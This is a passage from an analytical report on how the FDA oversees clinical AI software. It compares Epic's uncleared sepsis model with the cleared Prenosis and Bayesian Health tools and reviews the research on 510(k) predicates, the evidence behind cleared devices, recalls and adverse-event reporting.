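The change on single recommendations is enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA has said it will not enforce rules that legally apply. Software that recommends one specific antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on symptoms and earlier treatment, can now go on sale without FDA review. It is still legally a device, so the agency could later decide to enforce the rules. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how a developer should decide when only one option is clinically appropriate.

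Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease failed the recommendation criterion because it provided a specific output. The 2026 guidance drops that statement, and its examples of enforcement discretion include a tool that predicts heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA still intends to regulate the same tool if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, for lung transplants, the agency would not enforce the rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after surgery, but it would for software that predicts death in the hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate care.

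Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not specify which time frames qualify. Patel and colleagues describe two other Epic products, a deterioration index that predicts unplanned transfers to intensive care or deaths on the hospital floor, and a score for the risk of readmission within 30 days. The deterioration index closely resembles the FDA's examples of regulated software. The readmission score falls between the 24-hour and 90-day examples, so the agency could reasonably treat it either way.

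The FDA also removed two entries from its list of devices. One was software that suggested a specific chemotherapy drug from a patient's diagnosis and biopsy result. The exempt examples now include a similar function, provided it follows the drug's approved labeling. The other entry was software that identified patients with possible opioid addiction from their medical information, family history, prescription patterns and geographical data. The 2026 guidance does not mention such software. A wrong flag could lead a doctor to refuse someone pain relief, but the decision is rarely urgent, so the vendor now has a better argument that its product doesn't need review.

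The FDA's 2026 revision mostly changes where the rule on time-critical software appears. Covington describes the limit as moving from the recommendation criterion to the independent-review criterion, but the 2022 guidance already applied it to both. The FDA dropped the first of these grounds and reissued the document on January 29 to remove leftover references. The sepsis example still cites both criteria and refers to an alarm that supports time-critical decisions, so a vendor's sepsis alert would still be subject to review.

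Software may still be able to suggest sepsis without FDA review. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for some software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and lab values, and this software may name a single diagnosis when the others are highly improbable. A physician could consult such a tool and see sepsis on the list. The tool would also have to meet the other criteria, so one marketed for emergencies would probably not qualify.

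### Epic's unreviewed model

Epic's sepsis model closely fits the FDA's example of a device. It analyzes a patient's information for a life-threatening condition, and hospitals use it to trigger alerts. Epic (2021) has called the product a sepsis early warning system and written that it allows clinicians "to enact early treatment measures and save lives". Given that description, Epic would have difficulty arguing that the model isn't meant for urgent decisions.

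The public evidence that Epic's sepsis model lacks FDA clearance is strong but partly indirect. In 2022 MedTech Dive reported that neither Epic's tool nor one from its competitor Cerner had clearance, and that Epic declined to comment on the new guidance. Epic released version 2 that November, after the article. In 2026 the start-up Bayesian Health obtained clearance for a competing product, and CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports the company's claim that no other FDA-cleared AI device detects sepsis before a clinician suspects it. That claim would be false if Epic had obtained clearance, since its model scores patients whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health’s Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026) reports that many AI sepsis tools have run without FDA review as general clinical decision support.

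Besides arguing that the statute is silent on time, Epic could describe its product as a number in a column, because hospitals control the alerts. It could also point to local retraining. Thompson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has long left the practice of medicine alone, which might protect a tool a hospital builds for itself, but that vendors selling to several institutions would have to comply. Epic still controls the design of a model it supplies to hundreds of hospitals, so it looks much more like the vendor Thompson describes.

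### Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore

Prenosis, a small diagnostics company, sought FDA authorization for its Sepsis ImmunoScore and received it on April 2, 2024. The product went through the De Novo route, which is for new types of low- or moderate-risk device with no predicate (an earlier device to which the maker can compare its own). The review took 333 days, although the legal time limit is 120.

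The ImmunoScore works more like a lab test than an alarm. A clinician who already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture can order the score, which the software calculates once. The software uses up to 22 inputs, including two blood markers of inflammation that hospitals don't routinely measure, and averages the predictions of 1,000 decision trees. It reports a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories, and shows how much each input raised or lowered the score. This helps a doctor review the result, but the FDA still classified the software as a device.

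Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, which reproduces the FDA's decision summary, describes a validation study of 746 patients at three hospitals that had not supplied training data. Three physicians reviewed each patient's record to decide whether sepsis had occurred. The AUROC was 0.81, above the goal of 0.75 that Prenosis had set in advance. The results by category cover 698 patients:

| Risk category | Patients | Patients with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
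|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 | 3.0% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 | 12.7% |
| High | 276 | 101 | 36.6% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 | 69.7% |

If a hospital acted only on the top two categories, it would catch 124 of 151 sepsis cases (82% sensitivity), and 40% of the patients it acted on would have sepsis. The specificity would be 66%. More than a fifth of the patients in the study had sepsis, a far higher share than in a hospital's general population, because they were already under suspicion. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 had developed it before the result was available.

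The FDA was concerned about the seven patients with sepsis in the low-risk category, because a low score might delay treatment. Prenosis compared their outcomes with those of all the patients with sepsis. None of the seven died in the hospital, compared with about 13% of the whole group, and the agency accepted that patients whose risk the score underestimated tended to be less sick. Seven patients are too few to be very confident of this. The FDA also noted that physicians had judged patients from their own hospitals, although it recommends independent reviewers. Prenosis had outside physicians reassess 70 patients, and they agreed with the original judgment on 68.

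The authorization also created a regulatory category for other companies' products. The order (FDA, 2024) covers software that uses advanced algorithms to help predict or diagnose sepsis, with or without alarms. It puts this software in Class II, the moderate-risk class, and sets special controls, which are requirements specific to the category. Makers must test on representative patients, keep training data separate from test data, justify their performance goals clinically, and report results by site and demographic group. The label must summarize the development data and validation results. After the product goes on sale, the maker must monitor its performance and have a way to report that performance to users.

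The order sets no minimum sensitivity or positive predictive value, but it requires anyone who intends to market this type of device to apply first for 510(k) clearance by submitting a premarket notification. The FDA grants clearance if it finds the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

### Bayesian Health's flagging device

Bayesian Health submitted its application on March 6, 2025, and received clearance 420 days later, on April 30, 2026, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. It named Prenosis's ImmunoScore as its predicate, though the two products work differently. Bayesian's software monitors every adult in the emergency department or hospital, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. It uses 115 inputs, makes a new prediction within an hour of new data and displays a "Sepsis Risk High" flag. Prenosis warns on its label that the ImmunoScore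 is not for continuous monitoring or alerts. Bayesian argued that the differences raised no new questions of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA found the two products substantially equivalent.

The clearance letter and summary from the FDA (2026) describe a test on 7,732 encounters at four hospitals, of which 233 involved sepsis. A computer first set aside the encounters that showed no sign of infection and organ damage. Physicians judged the others and checked a sample of the ones the computer had set aside.

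| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, per encounter | 79.4% (185 of 233) | 74.2 to 84.6% |
| Specificity, per encounter | 89.5% (6,715 of 7,499) | 88.8 to 90.2% |
| PPV, per flag | 11.7% (221 of 1,895) | 10.0 to 13.2% |

Bayesian set a goal for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. The software met the goal for specificity but missed it for sensitivity, where the estimate itself was under 80%. To meet it, the software would have needed to catch about 198 of the 233 sepsis cases, 13 more than it did. The FDA cleared it anyway, based on the "totality of device performance", according to the summary.

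That decision is more defensible than it first appears. Bayesian's tool flagged 969 patient encounters at least once, and 185 of those were true positives, a per-encounter PPV of about 19%. This is less than half the 40% calculated above for the ImmunoScore, but only about 3% of Bayesian's encounters involved sepsis. At that prevalence, the ImmunoScore's sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 66% would give a PPV of about 7%. The comparison is unfair to the ImmunoScore, whose specificity would probably be higher in patients with no sign of infection, but it does suggest that Bayesian's low PPV comes largely from monitoring everyone.

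The summary leaves out how early the flags came. The study counted a flag as correct if it fell within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis, apparently including flags after onset. A hospital buying an early warning system would want to know how many patients the software flagged before their doctors started treatment, and it can't tell that from these figures. Bayesian's founder, Suchi Saria, told MedCity News that FDA clearance is "only the floor". The company has published separate evidence on patient outcomes, but the summary does not present any as a basis for clearance.

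| | Epic's sepsis model, version 2 | Sepsis ImmunoScore | Bayesian's flagging device |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA status | No known clearance | De Novo authorization, April 2024 | 510(k) clearance, April 2026 |
| Length of review | None known | 333 days | 420 days |
| Patients scored | Hospital and emergency patients | Adults with suspected sepsis and a blood culture order | All adults in acute care |
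| Timing | Every 15 minutes | Once per order | Within an hour of new data |
| Inputs | 66 features | Up to 22 | 115 |
| Output | Score from 0 to 100, with an alert if the hospital sets one | Score from 0 to 100 and a risk category | "Sepsis Risk High" flag |

### Statute, guidance or enforcement

For sepsis alerts, the gap is mainly one of enforcement. The FDA identified them as devices in September 2022, and Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model two months later. In April 2024 the agency created a specific category for sepsis software and required makers to apply before selling it. By August 2025, version 2 was running in hundreds of hospitals. If the FDA has objected privately, it has not stopped the model from spreading. The agency has never stated that it will leave sepsis alerts alone, so this is not formal enforcement discretion. When MedTech Dive asked about enforcement in 2022,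 a spokesperson said only that the FDA has discretion over "when to take appropriate risk-based actions".

The statute doesn't mention urgency, which gives vendors an argument for exemption, but it isn't the main obstacle to oversight. Section 520(o)(3) lets the health secretary bring an exempt software function back under device law by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The secretary must first give notice and take comments. A missed case of sepsis can be fatal, so the secretary could at least arguably issue such an order for sepsis predictors, however the FDA reads the recommendation criterion.

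The FDA may have practical reasons to hold back. Ordering hundreds of hospitals to switch off a warning system could harm patients if the alerts do some good, and Epic could challenge the FDA's reading of the statute in court. The clearance process also doesn't suit version 2 well, because the FDA normally reviews one product with known performance, while Epic's customers each train their own copy. The agency can authorize a predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker carry out specified updates without a new application. Bayesian's clearance does not include one, but Epic's model would probably need something like it to cover local retraining. These difficulties explain some delay, but not why the FDA has left the model's status unclear for four years.

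In the meantime, companies that seek review face a delay that others avoid. Bayesian Health waited 420 days for permission to market a type of product that Epic was already supplying. Record vendors had complained of the opposite imbalance with the model cards. But Bayesian said in its announcement that it was well placed to qualify for an extra Medicare payment from October 2026, which would go to hospitals that use the cleared device. That may attract start-ups that need a selling point, but a company whose predictor comes with the hospital's record system has much less to gain.

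The guidance is a bigger part of the problem for less urgent predictions. A tool that estimates long-term heart risk may be exempt, or may be a device that the FDA has chosen not to regulate. In either case, the FDA does not review its accuracy before it goes on sale. Some of these tools affect far more people than a sepsis alert does. The FDA's distinction makes sense if the main danger is that clinicians have no time to think, but it is less convincing if the danger is model errors that clinicians could not notice even with ample time.

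ONC's claim that the FDA covers algorithm safety is therefore right about the FDA's legal authority over sepsis alerts, but wrong in practice because the FDA has not reviewed all of them. Hospitals that buy the ImmunoScore or Bayesian's device get a label with validation results, and the maker must keep monitoring the product. These requirements replace much of what a model card offered and in some ways go further. Once the repeal takes effect, hospitals that use Epic's model will have neither an FDA-reviewed label nor a federal right to a model card.

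The claim is weakest for exempt software, which the FDA has no authority to regulate as a device. Congress exempted it on the condition that clinicians could review the basis for its recommendations, and the model cards were one way to give them that information. A vendor that stops explaining its tool could lose the exemption, but vendors judge for themselves whether they qualify, so the FDA might not find out unless someone complained.

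## What FDA clearance records show about AI devices

Nearly all the AI tools that the FDA reviews go through the 510(k) process. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) examined the 903 AI devices on the agency's public list up to August 2024 and found that 877 (97%) had come to market this way. Only 22 had taken the De Novo route, and two had gone through premarket approval, the strictest route, which is meant for high-risk devices. The assurance a hospital can take from FDA review therefore depends mostly on what the agency requires in a 510(k).

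### How a 510(k) works

In a 510(k), a company names at least one existing device, called a predicate, and tries to show that its new device is substantially equivalent. According to FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the two devices must have the same intended use. If their technology is also the same, they are equivalent. If the technology differs, the company must show that the difference raises no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

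Suppose a company sells software that marks possible collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and it names a rival's cleared product as the predicate. Because its software uses a different kind of neural network, the company needs data. It runs the software on 500 stored X-rays that radiologists have labeled and finds that it catches 91% of the collapsed lungs, compared with the 90% the rival reported. The two figures come from different patients, so they are not strictly comparable. The test also didn't change any patient's care, so the company has not shown that anyone gets treated sooner.

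The FDA accepts clinical data in a 510(k) but does not always require it, and performance data can also consist of laboratory tests and software validation. The agency says it usually decides within 90 days, but *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 151 days for the AI devices it cleared in 2024. The median for De Novo requests was 372 days, which gives companies a good reason to look for a predicate.

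After clearance, a company needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. The company decides whether a change is that significant. This judgment matters for software that a vendor retrains every year. The FDA can settle it in advance through a predetermined change control plan, but only 28 of the 168 AI devices it authorized in 2024 had one.

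### How predicates chain together

Almost any device legally on the market can be a predicate, including one the FDA cleared last year based on an earlier predicate. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, calls this daisy-chaining and notes that it soon becomes hard to tell how a particular device's equivalence was established.

Almarie and colleagues examined the predicates of AI devices cleared in 2024, meaning the earlier devices they were compared with to gain clearance. The public summaries of 155 devices listed a primary predicate, and there were 141 different predicates among them. The FDA had cleared 137 of these through the 510(k) route, so nearly all of them had also been cleared by comparison with an earlier device. The predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, and about a third were not AI devices.

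Sensitivity could decline along a chain of devices, each cleared by comparison with the one before. Suppose the first device finds 90% of cases, and the FDA accepts each successor if it is no more than five percentage points worse than its predicate. The second device could find 85%, the third 80% and the fifth 70%, and each would have passed a fair test against its predicate. This decline isn't inevitable, because companies usually want to advertise an improvement and the FDA can attach special controls to a category, as it did for sepsis software. But those controls set no minimum sensitivity, and Bayesian Health's sepsis device, which the FDA cleared although it missed its own sensitivity goal, can now serve as a predicate for another company's device.

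Some comparisons with predicates are also loose. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a survey of products for intensive care units, looked at 24 that the FDA had cleared through a 510(k). Most differed modestly from their predicates, for example by using a new algorithm or an extra data source. But the survey reports that three had predicates meant for a different condition, body part or type of image. The FDA must have interpreted "same intended use" broadly in those cases.

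Windecker and colleagues point out that a device can still serve as a predicate after its maker voluntarily recalls it, although a device that violates the law cannot. A recall may only mean that the company corrected a fault, so using a recalled device as a predicate is not always a cause for concern.

Comparison with a predicate device makes sense for small changes, since a company that fixes a minor problem in a mammography tool should not have to run a new trial each time. The method works badly when the first device in the series had little supporting evidence, because a later company can then show equivalence to a product that nobody has shown to help patients.

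### What the public summary contains

Most of what outsiders know about a cleared device comes from its 510(k) summary, a short document that the company writes. The federal regulation *Content and format of a 510(k) summary* (eCFR) requires the summary to identify the predicate, describe the device and how it works, state its intended use and compare its technology with the predicate's. If the FDA relied on performance data, the summary must also include a "brief discussion" of the laboratory and clinical tests, with a description of the patients "where applicable", and the company's conclusions from the tests.

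The regulation does not specifically require sensitivity or specificity, the number of participating hospitals, patients' age or race, or any information about the training data. But it lets the FDA require any other information the agency reasonably considers necessary, so the FDA could probably ask for these items without a new law.

Device applications to the FDA contain much more information than the public sees. The agency advises applicants to include reasonable and sufficient details of all test procedures and results. Carey reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA added 211 devices to its AI list in July 2025, it published releasable summaries but left out most of the information in the applications.

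The FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* had 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), but it is incomplete. It leaves out devices whose summaries the agency has not yet published, and the FDA only encourages sponsors to include information in their summaries that would help it identify AI products. In *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs compared the summaries of 119 software devices with their advertising and found that 12.6% had marketing that did not match the clearance, including some products sold as AI that the FDA had not cleared as AI.

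### What researchers found in the summaries

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed what the decision summaries of 691 AI devices that reached the market between 1995 and July 2023 reported about study design, accuracy, safety and bias. Only 368 summaries (53.3%) described any study design. Six of the 368 (1.6%) described randomized trials. Three summaries reported patient outcomes.

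Accuracy figures were also scarce. Sensitivity appeared in 24% of the summaries, specificity in 22% and positive predictive value in 6%. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300 people. If 30 of those 300 had the condition and the software detected 27 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as about 74%.

Windecker and colleagues studied a larger and later set of 903 devices and asked a slightly different question, whether the company had reported a clinical performance study. Companies had reported one for 505 devices (55.9%). The records for 218 (24.1%) included a statement that there was no such study, and the records for 180 (19.9%) had no information either way. Of the 505 studies, 193 were retrospective, meaning that researchers ran the software on existing records, 41 were prospective without randomization,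 and 12 were randomized. No design was reported for the other 259. Fewer than a third of the 505 studies had results by sex, and fewer than a quarter had results by age.

The 12 randomized trials found among 903 devices are twice the number Lin counted, though the list had grown by only about 31%. Some of the trials may belong to newer devices, but the documents are very terse, and the two teams probably also interpreted some of them differently. Both counts are inexact and small relative to the number of devices.

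Reporting has improved in some respects. Almarie and colleagues found that sensitivity was reported for 32% of the devices authorized in 2024, the patients' sex or race for 46%, and race or ethnicity alone for 15.5%. Lin and colleagues found that only 4.5% of the earlier summaries described the study population's demographics. They also found that safety assessments were reported less often for devices cleared from 2021 onward (13%) than for those cleared before (37%).

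### Testing the 1,357-device census

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. They first ran an automated search of PubMed, the database of medical research, for device and manufacturer names combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then used software to collect the trial registration numbers in the FDA's summary pages, and searched PubMed for papers carrying those numbers.

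Researchers linked 34 devices, or 2.5%, to a registered trial. Twelve of the trials had posted results, and 12 had a peer-reviewed paper. Three measured outcomes that patients would notice, which the researchers defined as death, serious illness, quality of life, daily functioning, or a hospital stay if that was the main endpoint. Of the other 31 trials, 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in for those outcomes, and three measured effects on workflow. The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's breakdown lists four as retrospective.

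Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials, which is surprisingly few because mammography AI was tested in one of the largest randomized trials of any medical software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reports the final results of that trial, known as MASAI. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the mammogram.

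The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after the mammogram missed them. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if the interval's upper limit was below 1.20, so AI narrowly met that standard. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

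MASAI used Transpara 1.7.0, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. FDA records list it as an aid for detecting lesions suspicious for cancer, cleared on June 2, 2021 (510(k) number K210404). This kind of device therefore belongs in the census, and MASAI is listed in the registry that the census searched. Yet MASAI does not seem to be among the 34 trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues classify none of them as taking place in a single country outside the United States, and MASAI took place only in Sweden. They cite an earlier paper from the trial in their introduction as an example of AI guiding radiologists.

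The census missed the MASAI trial because it identified trials through FDA summary pages, which companies write before clearance. ScreenPoint filed its application in February 2021, two months before the first woman entered the trial, so the summary could not have reported any findings. Any trial that independent researchers start after clearance is likely to be missed for the same reason. The search for papers would not have helped much, since MASAI's papers covered cancer detection, interval cancers and radiologists' workload, and the final one appeared in January 2026, after the cutoff.

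Other studies also suggest that the census, which found 34 trials, is an undercount. Lin and colleagues found 53 devices whose summaries reported at least some prospective data, and Windecker and colleagues found 53 prospective studies, 12 of them randomized, even though both teams worked from shorter lists than the census. Many of those studies may never have been registered, or the summary may not have given the registration number. The gap is wider for publications. Lin's team searched two research databases by hand for each device and found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 39.4% of devices. The census, which counted papers linked to a registered trial, found one for 0.9%.

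The FDA's list also gives each clearance its own row, and ScreenPoint alone had seven between 2018 and 2024, according to 510k Database's *K221347 Transpara 1.7.2*. When a trial tests one version, the others therefore look untested. Whether that is unfair depends on how much the versions differ. The FDA cleared Transpara 1.7.2 in August 2022, while the MASAI trial was still enrolling women. According to Innolitics' *Transpara 1.7.2*, a test on 10,690 past examinations had shown that this version was no worse than its predicate. That is reasonable evidence for a small update, though it is not a trial of the new version.

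| Study | Devices | Where the researchers looked | Randomized or registered trials | Patient outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | FDA decision summaries | 6 randomized | 3 |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | FDA website and summaries | 12 randomized | Not counted |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | Trial numbers in FDA pages, PubMed | 34 registered | 3 |

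The census found three devices with a trial whose main endpoint was a patient outcome, but it could include only trials that the FDA's pages or an automated search revealed. It therefore doesn't establish that only three devices were tested on patient outcomes. The broad finding would still hold if the search had missed two trials for every one it found, because the total would then be 102 trials, covering about 7.5% of the devices.

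How much this matters varies with the product. Of the 211 devices the FDA listed in July 2025, Carey counted 58 that were software for managing and processing radiology images. A program that sharpens a scan does not need a mortality trial. But the value of a tool that prompts a nurse to act on a possible infection depends on what the nurse does next, which accuracy on old records cannot show. The published totals mostly cover the first kind of product. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* cites a 2026 study that found the whole record concentrated in image-rich specialties, with few devices from many other specialties that see large numbers of patients.

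Outcome trials are also expensive because they have to be large. Abulibdeh and colleagues would require trials of at least 2,000 people after clearance. At MASAI's rates, 2,000 women would have three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two groups. MASAI had more than 50 times as many women and still did not find a definite reduction. A sepsis trial of 2,000 patients, 3% of whom had the condition, would include 60 cases, and perhaps eight deaths if mortality were 13%. For many devices, a trial that only met the minimum would be expensive but too small to show whether the device improves outcomes.

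### Recalls

Recalls offer some evidence of what happens after a device goes on sale. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some more than once, in 182 recall events. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these events.

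Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell to more hospitals, so more people can notice a fault.

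They also found that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. This comparison is somewhat biased because most AI devices are recent and any late recalls have not happened yet. Part of the pattern still seems real, since the team's survival analysis, which accounts for short follow-up, estimates that companies recall 3.4% of AI devices in the first year and a further 4.8% over the next four.

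In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) analyzed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices. The raw recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one. Ren, Zheng and colleagues then estimated how each characteristic changed the risk of recall over time while holding the others constant.

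| Clinical study in the public record | Devices | Recalled | Raw recall rate | Modeled risk within one year, typical radiology device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.9% |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 5.4% |

The raw recall rates differ by a factor of three, but most of the difference disappears in the statistical model. Devices whose records did not say whether there was a study had a hazard ratio of 1.39, meaning a 39% higher risk of recall at any given time than similar devices with a study. The 95% credible interval, which has a 95% probability of containing the true value under the model, runs from 0.84 to 3.52 and so includes 1, which would mean no effect.

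Ren and colleagues nonetheless report a higher likelihood of recall, because they counted an effect as real if its estimated probability of being in that direction was at least 80%. That rule accepts up to a one-in-five chance that the effect is zero or in the opposite direction. It is a fair way to choose effects for further study, but a weak basis for saying that a missing study makes a recall more likely.

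Hardware probably explains much of the drop. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with a physical machine and 2.1% of software-only devices, with an estimated hazard ratio of 4.45. Lee's team did not adjust for hardware. If scanner makers report clinical studies less often than makers of pure software, a comparison that ignores hardware will wrongly attribute recalls for machine faults to the lack of a study.

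The model may also underestimate the effect of a clinical study. It uses a statistical technique that shrinks weak effects toward zero, and it holds constant the problems that users reported after the device went on sale, such as difficulty using it as intended. If poor testing leads to those problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. The evidence is consistent with clinical studies having no benefit, a modest one or a large one. Only 14 of the 664 pure software devices, the group that includes sepsis predictors, were recalled, which is too few to settle the question for that group.

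Recalls are a poor measure of a model's accuracy. Lin and colleagues counted 40 recalled devices and list an example fault for each. The faults include low battery life, a broken locking mechanism, flipped images and software that could bring up another patient's scan. Only one entry describes software with low sensitivity. An alert that misses a third of cases might do more harm than any of the other faults, but it can go unnoticed because the device appears to work normally.

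### Adverse-event reports

The FDA also collects reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths in a database called MAUDE. Reporting is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for clinicians. Lin and colleagues found 489 reports for the 691 devices they studied, all about just 36 products. Of these reports, 458 were of malfunctions, 30 of injuries and one of a death.

These numbers are low for such widely used products. The devices may be safe, but the numbers are low at least partly because people rarely report errors. A doctor can see that a scanner has stopped working, but when software fails to flag a patient, the doctor sees an ordinary chart and may never learn that there should have been a warning. Even when the diagnosis comes late, it is natural to assume that the case was difficult.

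*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined reports in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device adverse events, on AI devices authorized from 2010 through 2023. Much of the data was missing, and the rest was often inaccurate, vague or misleading. The database has no place to record the facts most relevant to an AI error, such as how large and representative the training data were.

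Ren and colleagues combined MAUDE with safety notices that manufacturers had issued in 18 European countries and still found no report for 826 of the 903 devices. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The researchers' search may have missed reports filed under other names. But a hospital that checked these databases before buying would often have found nothing, even if the product had a problem.

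### Missing public evidence and missing evidence

All of these studies rely on public information, and a company may have tested its product without publishing the result. Windecker's three groups help to separate missing evidence from unpublished evidence. For the 218 devices recorded as having no clinical study, the evidence was probably missing when the FDA made its decision, although some of those companies may have tested their software on stored images and classed the work as laboratory testing. For the 180 devices with no record of whether a study was done, the evidence could be either missing or unpublished. The remaining 259 devices had a study, but outsiders cannot judge its quality because its design is not stated.

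Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed validation work that manufacturers did not publish, and that the FDA has monitoring methods the public does not see. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so their figures cannot show whether AI products have less supporting evidence than a typical infusion pump or blood-pressure cuff.

If the FDA already has a good study on file, it could have the company publish a fuller summary. This would cost little, though some vendors would object that it revealed trade secrets. If no study exists, somebody has to pay for new research. FDA staff could find out how common each situation is by taking a sample of the 180 records whose public summaries don't describe a study and comparing each summary with the full submission, which outside researchers cannot easily do.

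A hospital choosing a product knows that the FDA found the device equivalent to an earlier one. By Lin's figures, the clearance summary omits the device's sensitivity in about three quarters of cases, so the hospital would not know it unless the vendor agreed to share unpublished results.

Hospitals have even less information about a tool that has never been through clearance, as seems to be the case for Epic's sepsis model. Such a tool has no FDA summary and does not appear in any of these counts. Outsiders know about its accuracy only through researchers who tested it on a customer's patient records.

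## What audits of sepsis predictors found

An early outside test of Epic's sepsis model came from UCHealth, a Colorado hospital system that licensed the model in 2017, a year before its usually cited release date. Bennett and colleagues analyzed version 1's scores from 8,206 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. The warning score that the hospitals already used had an AUROC of 0.62. But the model's score reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first drew blood for a lactate test, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. UCHealth did not run the model in its emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

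Epic itself reported better figures, with an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. In *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, a lecture to Ohio hospitals, Tarabichi (2021) adds that Epic developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, and that 16% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

### The Michigan audit

The best-known audit followed in 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published a study of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at each patient's first alert.

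Epic disputed the findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes a company statement that the researchers had picked a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients. Epic recommended a higher threshold for attending physicians and nurses. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have caught fewer than the 33% of cases it caught at the lower one. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which measures how well the scores rank patients regardless of the threshold.

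Epic's stronger argument was that the model would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed" by doctors. Those patients accounted for about 7% of the roughly 2,540 stays that involved sepsis. The model raised alerts on 18% of all stays, or about 6,900, so staff would have assessed about 38 flagged patients for each of the 183. If an assessment took two minutes, that would be an hour and a quarter, which is little work for catching a case of sepsis. But this assumes that staff would still check carefully after dozens of unhelpful alerts, and that the useful alert would come early enough to change the patient's treatment. The audit used past records, so it could not test either assumption.

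### Why Epic's figures were higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the difference to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic counted patients whom hospitals had billed for sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. According to Singh, Epic had in essence trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognized, at the time they recognized it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and discarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

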